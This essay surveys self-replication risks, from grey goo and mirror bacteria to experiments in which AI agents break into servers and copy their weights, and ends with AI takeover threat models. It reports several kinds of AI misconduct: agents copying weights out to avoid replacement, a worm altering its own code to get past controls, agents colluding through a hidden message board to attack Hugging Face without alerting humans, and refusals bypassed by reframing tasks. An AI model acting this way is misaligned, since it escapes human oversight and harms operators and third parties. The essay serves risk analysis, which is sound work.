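Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere. He put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon, so machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms. The smallest plausible replicator would contain some 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds,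 or just over two hours.

Several things would slow the machines down. They would need about a month to spread around the globe on the wind from a single release site, although releasing them in many places at once could shorten this greatly. They would also run short of some elements, such as sulphur. The designs Freitas examined contained much more of it than living things do, and gathering it could make replication up to 41 times slower. Very slow replicators would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which by his estimate would mean removing somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year.

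He considered waste heat the tightest limit on speed. Turning biomass into machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T. If the last doubling releases an amount of heat E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the temperature above T is

t = E / (4πr²εσT⁴ − S),

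where r is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the power of the sunlight that already warms the planet. With a warming limit of 4°C, which Freitas took to be about what climate scientists would notice at once, he obtained roughly 20 months. If the machines could heat the planet to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take only about 12 days.

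By his own figures, 20 months is probably too long. At that pace, the last doubling alone would release about 5 × 10^23 joules, but he estimates that the biosphere holds only about 10^23 joules of chemical energy, and his equation already counts the sunlight. Releasing 10^23 joules at the same rate would take about four months. The comparison with Drexler's "matter of days" still holds as long as the machines stay cool enough to escape notice.

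Heat would therefore warn people about the machines, but they would still need a way to stop them. Freitas argues that monitoring would reveal the machines early enough for defenders to respond with nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. No one has built such defences. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes effective countermeasures as feasible but says they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, objects that a real arms race would involve more devious strategies than Freitas considered, and that other nanotechnological weapons would probably come first.

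Freitas already thought that a replicator able to eat the biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident, and Drexler came to emphasise this too. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, argues that manufacturing with nanotechnology does not require free-living replicators. A factory can keep its tiny tools fixed in place and supply them with materials, power and instructions from outside, so the tools stop working when the supply stops. A free-living replicator would have to carry equipment for finding and digesting food, which would make it harder to design and no better at making products. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler calls systems that do not replicate themselves simpler and more efficient, and complains that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues.

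Phoenix and Drexler thought that making a runaway replicator would take a deliberate and difficult engineering effort, though they did not claim it was physically impossible. Their argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about a factory accident, but it offers little reassurance about a weapon. It also depends on manufacturers choosing the simpler design.

### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria are the nearest thing to free-living nanomachines, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating a new kind, called mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing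 life because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

Some researchers had hoped to make mirror bacteria. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church imagined mirror life in *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church later joined the group that issued the warning. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that the same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria from most of what kills ordinary ones. Bacteriophages could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria or respond properly. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species,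 including humans.

The main uncertainty is whether births would outpace deaths. Mirror bacteria would have less food because they could not easily use many of the sugars and other nutrients that ordinary life produces. Cooper and Sweere expect this to slow their growth without starving them, since some nutrients have no handedness. Births can still outpace deaths when growth is slow if deaths are rare enough. A bacterium that divides one-tenth as often as its rivals but dies one-twentieth as often has twice their R.

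Mirror bacteria would probably be unable to attach to tissue and invade it as ordinary pathogens do. But bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and Cooper and Sweere argue that mirror bacteria could do harm simply by multiplying there. Some immune defences, such as corrosive forms of oxygen, do not depend on molecular handedness, but nobody knows how much they would help. People with either of two inherited disorders that disable part of the immune system suffer severe infections early in life, and at least 40 per cent die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables, though they admit the comparison is imperfect.

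If this is right, mirror bacteria could also infect many species and live in soil or water between infections, the two advantages that let a pathogen kill its last host. Some existing antibiotics should still work on them, which might help individual patients, but people could not treat every forest and ocean with antibiotics.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the group's technical report, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. This uncertainty is a fair objection to any confident prediction. The case is stronger on immunity, because experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the processing that normally precedes an immune response and do not reliably trigger antibodies. There is less direct evidence that mirror bacteria could establish themselves in the wild,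 and Cooper and Sweere themselves call for more study of whether natural molecules there would be toxic to the bacteria. But the most direct test would require making the organism, and if the warning is correct, a single escape could be irreversible.

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, a 2026 article, objects that the debate has neglected the possible benefits of mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues consider the benefits limited, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supports a wide barrier around the technology but concedes that the barrier may rule out some beneficial research.

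During 2025 and 2026, official advice moved towards preventing mirror organisms while allowing work on mirror molecules. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that experts at a government roundtable in January 2025 called for a clear distinction between the two. WHO (2026) made the same distinction in a question-and-answer document, separating mirror molecules from self-replicating mirror life. According to a summary by United Nations University, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". These bodies base the distinction on self-replication because an escaped organism can multiply, while escaped molecules only become more dilute.

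Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go further in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urging the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others are. There is probably still time for such measures. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and two members of the group estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. But the UN board concluded in March 2026 that this ability was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

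### When a mindless replicator is dangerous

A replicator without a mind can wipe out a species if it can get what it needs wherever that species lives, multiplies faster than its copies are removed, and can persist after its victims are gone. It must also reach the last isolated groups or leave them too small to recover. The chytrid fungus seems to have met these conditions for some frogs. No known pathogen meets them all for humans, but mirror bacteria might, and so might nanomachines that could eat any living thing.

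A replicator could destroy a civilisation without killing everyone. It could kill or disable the people who supply food, water and power, or destroy the crops they depend on, as long as the disruption outlasted stores and substitutes. It would not need to understand any of this, because mutation and natural selection can get it past some obstacles over many generations, as they have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

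People have the most control over replicators that do not yet exist. Creating a mirror bacterium or a free-living nanomachine would take considerable skill, money and effort, so funders and governments have many chances to stop the work. People also control much of how existing pathogens travel. Ships, for example, brought black rats and the pathogens they carried to Christmas Island.

How hard a replicator is to control after its release depends on the kind of replicator. Isolating the sick and vaccinating the healthy eventually eradicated smallpox. Keepers can cure captive frogs of the chytrid fungus quite easily, but they have no practical way to treat every frog in the wild. A mirror bacterium established in soil and water would be even harder to remove, because it could live there without infecting anything.

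## Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves

AI systems that copy themselves already exist, at least in the laboratory. Such a system has to gain access to another computer, move its files there, start a working copy, and leave that copy able to do the same. In most experiments so far, the researchers told the system to replicate and either did one of these steps for it or made one easy. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which steps the system carried out itself.

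### From prompts to whole models

One of the earliest of these replicators consisted only of text. In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that look up old messages when they draft a reply. If an assistant retrieved a message containing the worm, the model followed the worm's instructions and repeated them in its reply, which carried them to another person's mailbox. Developers can break this cycle by changing the assistants. Air and colleagues treat the worm as a different threat from a model that copies itself.

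In December 2024 Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported tests in which whole models copied themselves. They built agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and told each agent to make a separate running copy of itself on a computer it could already use. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. Copying took roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models do well, such as writing code and typing commands. With so few trials, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 60 and 98 per cent.

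In the group's larger study, from March 2025, 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including some built on models of only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70 per cent of its trials, according to Air and colleagues. None of these agents had to break into any system. The studies show that once someone has supplied the account and the hardware, making a copy is ordinary system administration, which many models could already do in early 2025.

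An agent on the open internet would have to find the account and the hardware itself. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, covers these skills too. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models of the time and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models passed many of the individual tasks. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a task that a model completes in only 7 per cent of single attempts scores 50 per cent.

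The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which developed the benchmark, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. It concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes every one might still fail to complete them in sequence. If replication took four independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 80 per cent of the time, it would complete all four in only 41 per cent of attempts. Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that measured success rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

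### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published more than 1,000 runs that combined the steps of self-replication. They told each agent to break into a named server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. The researchers had written the server's application themselves, with one simple flaw, no defences and a stored login that gave full access to the machine. The agent had to find the flaw and work out how to use it.

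An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of its own model in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 per cent, but it installed Qwen's weights, not its own. Both rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and they fall to 27 and 72 per cent if refusals count as failures. The larger but older Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in nine, which is 19 per cent of the runs it attempted and 7 per cent of all runs.

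Samples of this size allow only rough comparisons. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B already matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since both had a success rate of 33 per cent, but either model's true rate could be between the low twenties and the high forties. The improvement within Anthropic's models is too large to be luck. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 6 of 37.

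Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 in the copying stage, not the break-in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs but produced only six working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs and produced 29. The break-in was evidently too easy to tell these models apart, so their high success rates are weak evidence of how they would do against a well-protected server. The small Qwen model found it harder, failing at the break-in in 20 of its 48 runs and at a later point in 12. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying stage to timed-out transfers or to agents running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and do not regard these as limits of ability. But an agent that runs out of context has still failed to replicate, and a better harness would have to fix that.

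The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies, by starting new runs from machines that earlier agents had set up. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second target in 10 of 114 runs. They succeeded against a third in 6 of the 94 runs they attempted and refused another 327, and a refusal stops further copying just as a failure does.

A separate trial used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and did not intervene again. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent copied itself to the second machine, that copy spread to the third, and the next copy spread to the fourth, each time through a different flaw. The researchers stopped the trial there, with the last copy still able to attack. They had set up each machine so that its next target always appeared under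 the same name, so the agents did not have to search for it. One successful chain shows that such chains are possible but is little evidence of how often they would succeed.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

Palisade's agents attacked one named machine at a time. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, released a worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, and left it to run for a week. They did not give it a list of the machines or their vulnerabilities. They repeated this 15 times. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

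The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws identified.

The worm grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, which takes between four and five doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. It may have grown faster in the first days, before it ran out of easier machines to infect, but it was plainly slow compared with Code Red, which doubled every 23 minutes.

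The agent ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. Small models tend to be bad at hacking. They repeat failed attacks, lose track of passwords they have found and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues suspect that such models have lacked information more than the ability to reason, so they built a harness to supply that information. The harness divides the work into phases and checks that the agent has finished each one before it can start the next. It also keeps notes, gives the model advice suited to its situation, and lets copies share what they find so that they don't duplicate work.

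The people who built the harness therefore deserve part of the credit, and the same model might have spread much less with a simpler harness. But the harness is software that is copied along with the model, so it is part of what replicates. The result also casts doubt on earlier tests that small models failed, because they may have failed only because they lacked a good harness.

By reading published warnings, the worm exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. WannaCry used a fixed method, which stopped working on any machine whose owner had installed the right patch. A worm that reads each new warning can keep learning new methods and try them on machines whose owners have not yet patched the flaws.

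Machines without a suitable processor received only the harness and sent their queries to infected machines that could run the model. The average of 20.4 includes copies with and without the model. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies redirect their queries when one of the machines running the model goes down. This is true as long as some of those machines survive, but if defenders cleaned all of them, the remaining copies would have no model to do their planning.

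Every machine in the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. A real company would have a mix of vulnerable and well-protected machines, so the experiment probably overestimates how far this worm would spread. The worm was also built without any means of hiding, which would normally lead to an underestimate, but this made no difference in a network where nobody was looking for it.

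### Fifteen television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto researchers ran their models on data-centre processors, although Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models would also fit on a top consumer graphics card. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead. They published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026 for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI models can be made to do. They tested the parts of such a replicator separately and did not build a complete one.

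One part of self-replication is running the copied model. Researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android television boxes for about 55 dollars each and divided Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, among them. Each box held two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take 21 minutes.

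A replicator also has to get its model running on unfamiliar hardware each time it reaches a new kind of device. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, managed this on eight of nine types of hardware, from small circuit boards to server processors. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that passing notes from one generation to the next raised the model's success rate at set-up from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

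Copies of the earlier worm Code Red could never repair the faults they inherited, and exact copies of model weights can't improve either. But the notes can change from copy to copy while the weights stay the same, so later generations could become better at spreading without retraining. The experiment shows improvement only in set-up, and the notes could also pass on mistakes.

Zhou and Freeman tested the spread itself on eight emulated Android devices whose debugging interface required no login. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four trials out of five and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could do this by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that this falls far short of a household replicator. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte,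 so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and the experiment did not show that Llama 3.1 8B could spread to other devices on its own.

Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound on real-world success because they made the break-in trivial. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

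The researchers forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports this as a forecast that small models would be able to replicate on their own by then, which is a stronger claim. The forecast extends the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general benchmarks into one score, so two models with the same score may differ considerably in their ability to set up servers. Even if a small model did match GLM-5.2, it would be matching a result from a test that involved no real break-in.

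### Copies that nobody asked for

The experiments described so far measure capability, because people told the systems to spread or to practise the skills for it. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured capability had risen twelvefold in two years.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, from September 2025, Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would copy themselves without instructions. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running as demand rose and fell, on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for starting and stopping copies of programs. Some agents also faced the threat of termination. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the level the researchers had set for a serious risk of uncontrolled replication. These agents made copies that no one had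 requested, but the cluster existed to make copies, and starting more of them is the normal response to heavy demand. An agent that starts ten copies where three would do may have misjudged the load. The test is better evidence that agents can multiply by accident than that they try to spread.

In other tests, agents have tried to leave their developers' control under stronger provocation. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and others, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. They also cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition. No model escaped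 in these tests, because the weights were dummies.

The gap between 0.5 and 80 per cent came from what a single model had learned about its situation, so propensity is not a fixed property that one test can measure. A model that never tries to copy itself in the situations UK AISI tested may still do so in others.

Guan and colleagues saw a milder form of unrequested behaviour. They had given their worm the goal of spreading but hadn't told it to alter its own code, which it did on several occasions after failed attempts or to get past local security controls. They had expected that software inside the worm's machines could not contain it, so they enforced the network's isolation from outside those machines.

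Air and colleagues suggest that future training may make uninstructed copying more common. Developers increasingly train models to pursue long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and has more computers. None of the experiments here tests this prediction.

The Qwen models often refused to attack a server, saying they had no authorisation, but the researchers could often get round this by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. Anyone with an open model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing. Someone who releases a replicator on purpose needs only a model that follows orders, even if it has no tendency to spread.

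| Experiment | Told to replicate? | What the system copied | Who opened the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | Yes, by the text of the worm | The text | The assistants read incoming email | Spread between test email assistants |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Yes | Its own weights and harness | The researchers | 5 of 10 trials (Llama), 9 of 10 (Qwen) |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Yes | Its own weights and harness | The researchers | 11 of 32 systems could replicate |
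| Black and colleagues | Yes, one skill at a time | Varied by task | Varied; many services were simulated | Best model above 50% on 15 of 20 families, given ten attempts |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | Its own weights, harness and prompt | The agent, against a deliberately weak server | 16 of 48 runs; 27% with refusals |
| Air and colleagues, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Qwen's weights and a harness | The agent, against the same server | 29 of 36 runs; 72% with refusals |
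| Guan and colleagues | Yes | The harness, plus the model where it could run | The worm, through planted flaws | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | Yes | A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B | The researchers left it open | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Further instances | The cluster software made copying easy | Over half of 21 models above the risk threshold |

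### Between the laboratory and the internet

The targets are the easiest part of these experiments to criticise. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a far less alarming outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues largely concede this, noting that their servers had no web application firewall or intrusion detection and that real applications rarely hold a login to the machine they run on. They also note that attackers are improving. In a separate incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos exploited real flaws it had found and escaped from its test environment, though it did not copy any weights.

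A copy that fails can try again, which weakens the objection that success rates are low. In the Palisade runs against a third target, copies succeeded in about 6 per cent of the attempts they made. Successful replications took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, a copy would need about 16 hours to produce another. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time a copy could make about 15 others, or three if refusals count as failures, so R would be well above 1 in either case.

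But the calculation assumes a steady supply of servers that are as vulnerable as the test targets, have powerful processors and are easy to find. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside experiments, but they did not test this step. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and a replicator stops growing when it runs out of them.

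Size is another difficulty. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and sending it within an hour requires a steady 260 megabits per second. This would be conspicuous on an office network, but transfers of this size are routine in data centres that run AI models. Most machines able to run the model are in data centres. Palisade's agents used several transfer methods, which makes it harder to write a rule that catches all of them. In some runs they downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this. A defender looking for infected machines sending out huge files would have missed those copies. An operator who knew what normally ran on the machines would still be able to see the new processes and heavy processor use.

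Television boxes are easy to break into, but running the model on them is hard. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap boxes leave the factory with an exposed interface like the one in Anthropic's test. Kimwolf, a botnet without AI, infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. But each box in the experiment had at most 4 gigabytes of memory, so the files of GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of more than 250 boxes.

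Models that fit on such devices are much less reliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial with one very small model is only anecdotal evidence, but it gives some idea of how far such models are from breaking into a network and managing a copy of themselves.

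Household replicators would also be slow. Tom's Hardware cites Anthropic's estimate that setting up a model at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. It calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time even at the fastest rate. That total is correct, but it is misleading as an objection because copies work in parallel. If every copy made another every 28 hours and nothing interfered, there would be more than two million copies after 21 doublings, or just over 24 days.

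Slowness matters more because it gives people time to remove copies. When internet providers quarantined customers infected with the 2016 botnet Mirai, they cleared 92 per cent of the infections within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If the removal rate is constant, an infection under quarantine lasts five and a half days on average. At 28 to 51 hours per copy, a replicator could make between two and five new copies in that time, so quarantine on that scale would slow it without stopping it.

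A model spread over fifteen boxes would be much more fragile, since it stops when any one of them drops out. At the same rate of removal, the group would lose a box about every nine hours, but it would need at least 71 hours to set up one new copy. It would have to hold spare boxes or keep capturing new ones just to keep running. This calculation leaves out owners who unplug their boxes, which would make things even harder for the replicator.

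A more practical worm would use ordinary code for routine work and call on AI only when it meets something unexpected, as Tom's Hardware suggests. It would be faster than a replicator that uses a model for every step, and few of its hosts would need to run a model. The Toronto worm already divides its hosts in this way. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, fairly describes Palisade's system as "more a worm with a planner attached". He meant this as reassurance, but Code Red and Slammer had no planner, and owners could stop either with a single patch. Defenders facing a worm with a planner would have to close many flaws at once, or find and clean the relatively few machines that do its planning.

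## Whether an AI must copy itself to take control

A system that spreads across badly defended computers controls those computers and little else, as the Slammer worm did in 2003. It would need much more than extra machines to control governments, armies and the people who could switch it off. It might also need copies of itself, depending on what a takeover involves.

### What counts as a takeover

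An AI takeover requires control that humans did not grant and cannot take back. AI systems have control if they prevail whenever they conflict with humans over the largest matters, such as who governs, what armies do and whether people live. Humans cannot take control back if nothing they could still do, even together, would restore it. An AI that holds a hospital's records hostage for a week has not taken over, because its control is narrow and temporary. Knowingly and freely handing all government to AI forever might be a terrible mistake, but it would not be a takeover because humans would have granted the control.

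An AI system seizes control when humans lose the means to overrule it, and it keeps control only while it goes on working. If a system disarmed every government and then broke down five years later because nobody replaced its processors, it would have seized control and then lost it without any human taking it back. The argument about copying is mostly about seizing control, because a system that has already disarmed its opponents has less need to hide from them.

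### The argument that copying is necessary

The case for necessity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To take control, an AI system must survive attempts to switch it off and must act in many places at once.
2. Only copies that it has made itself, on machines outside human control, give it both.
3. So an AI system must copy itself to take control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it could be true for the uninteresting reason that any AI skilled enough for a takeover could presumably also copy itself, even if it never did. A better test is to imagine an AI that has all the same skills but cannot access its own weights or start new instances. If it could still take control, copying is not necessary.

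The first half of premise 1 is too strong. A system has to survive shutdown attempts only if people make them, and people may not notice that anything is wrong or may disagree about what to do. They may also depend on the system too much to shut it down. A government that has let AI run its tax collection and air defence for ten years can't switch it off without first rebuilding whatever the AI replaced.

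The second half is more plausible. A human ruler acts in many places through people who obey, and an AI might do so too. But a single instance of a language model can follow only a limited number of conversations, so running a large organisation with language models takes many instances. A more careful version of premise 1 would therefore say that a takeover requires many instances that nobody shuts down in time. Premise 2 then fails if someone other than the AI can supply the instances and something other than outside copies can prevent the shutdown.

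### Hundreds of agents that OpenAI started

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were unintentionally impossible.

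OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to leave messages in a software store that they all used. The investigators, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, counted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site from which some of Palisade's agents had downloaded model weights. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of its systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

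The group didn't have to replicate to reach this size, because it could recruit agents that OpenAI had started. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, some of which also found the message board. Most of the agents that found it could be persuaded to help. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

The agents also divided up the work. One gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

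Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents could not start new agents at will during the period she studied. She thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do it, it would probably have told the others. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Hugging Face's report describes a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes", which sounds like replication. OpenAI's technical report describes a small control program that agents installed on hijacked machines and that fetched new commands every five seconds. The fleet was probably software of this kind. If so, what kept restarting itself inside Hugging Face was a tool, and the models that gave it commands were running at OpenAI.

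This was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They gave little thought to humans. The models were also unusual. The one that did most of the damage was an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold.

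The incident shows that a developer can itself supply the many instances, and that those instances can work together on something the developer never approved. That removes half of the support for premise 2. The other half concerns the off switch, which OpenAI did eventually use, so on this point the incident gives less support to the view that copying is unnecessary.

### Taking over the company first

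Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, sketches how a later group of agents might get from such an episode to a takeover without leaving the company. The scenario begins with a rogue deployment, a set of instances running on the company's own computers that no human started or watches. These agents weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit each new model into the group. Meanwhile the company hands more of its research and operations to AI because that is faster, and the group ends up directing the development of later models. By then governments and armed forces may depend so heavily on those models that the group can seize power over these institutions too.

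The evidence is best for the beginning of this chain. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes METR's finding that models inside four leading AI companies could already start small unauthorised deployments but were still poor at keeping them hidden.

Starting such a deployment is arguably self-replication, since the agent launches more instances of its own model. But those instances run on the company's own machines, whereas premise 2 requires machines outside human control. If the company had already given an AI enough instances and trust, the AI could skip this step.

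Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. She is judging how the agents behaved, including their willingness to cooperate and the ambition of their schemes. In terms of power, 700 agents inside one company's servers had made very little progress towards a takeover. The later steps in her chain also depend on people. The company would have to miss or tolerate the group while it trained several generations of models, and governments would have to hand over things that matter.

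Agents that object to an attack may not give the others away. In July, the agents rarely thought about alerting a human, and Cotra says that those that did all decided against it. Some refused to take part in the attack, and a few even took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, but none of this brought in a human.

Redwood Research argues that unapproved coordination among today's agents could help a later takeover even if these agents have no long-term plans, for example by leaving behind a lasting foothold or ideas that spread to future models. In a small instance of this on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Because the files outlasted the agents that made them, the later agents could benefit without any model having to be copied.

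### Institutions, coups and disease

A takeover might not need a group of scheming agents. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control through many small, sensible decisions. A state considers the interests of its citizens partly because it needs them to work, pay taxes and fight, and a company considers those of its workers and customers for similar reasons. If AI systems do the work, these institutions can run without most people and have less reason to serve them. Any firm or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind those that don't.

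In this scenario, no AI system copies itself. Companies buy the instances and put them to work. It is less clear whether the outcome is a takeover in the sense used here, since people approve each step and perhaps no AI system is trying to gain power. But nobody approves the final state, in which the systems' decisions settle what happens and people cannot regain control, so it seems right to count that as a takeover. The main uncertainty is whether matters would go that far. People who own the AI companies, or vote for those who regulate them, might keep enough influence to change course, provided that the systems still obey them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would also erode the influence people have through voting and ownership. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent.

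Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider a faster route to control in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and it can fail because soldiers refuse to shoot or officials refuse to sign orders. An AI workforce that obeys one leader removes this obstacle. AI systems with a secret built-in loyalty, installed by people who believe the systems are neutral, might also remove it.

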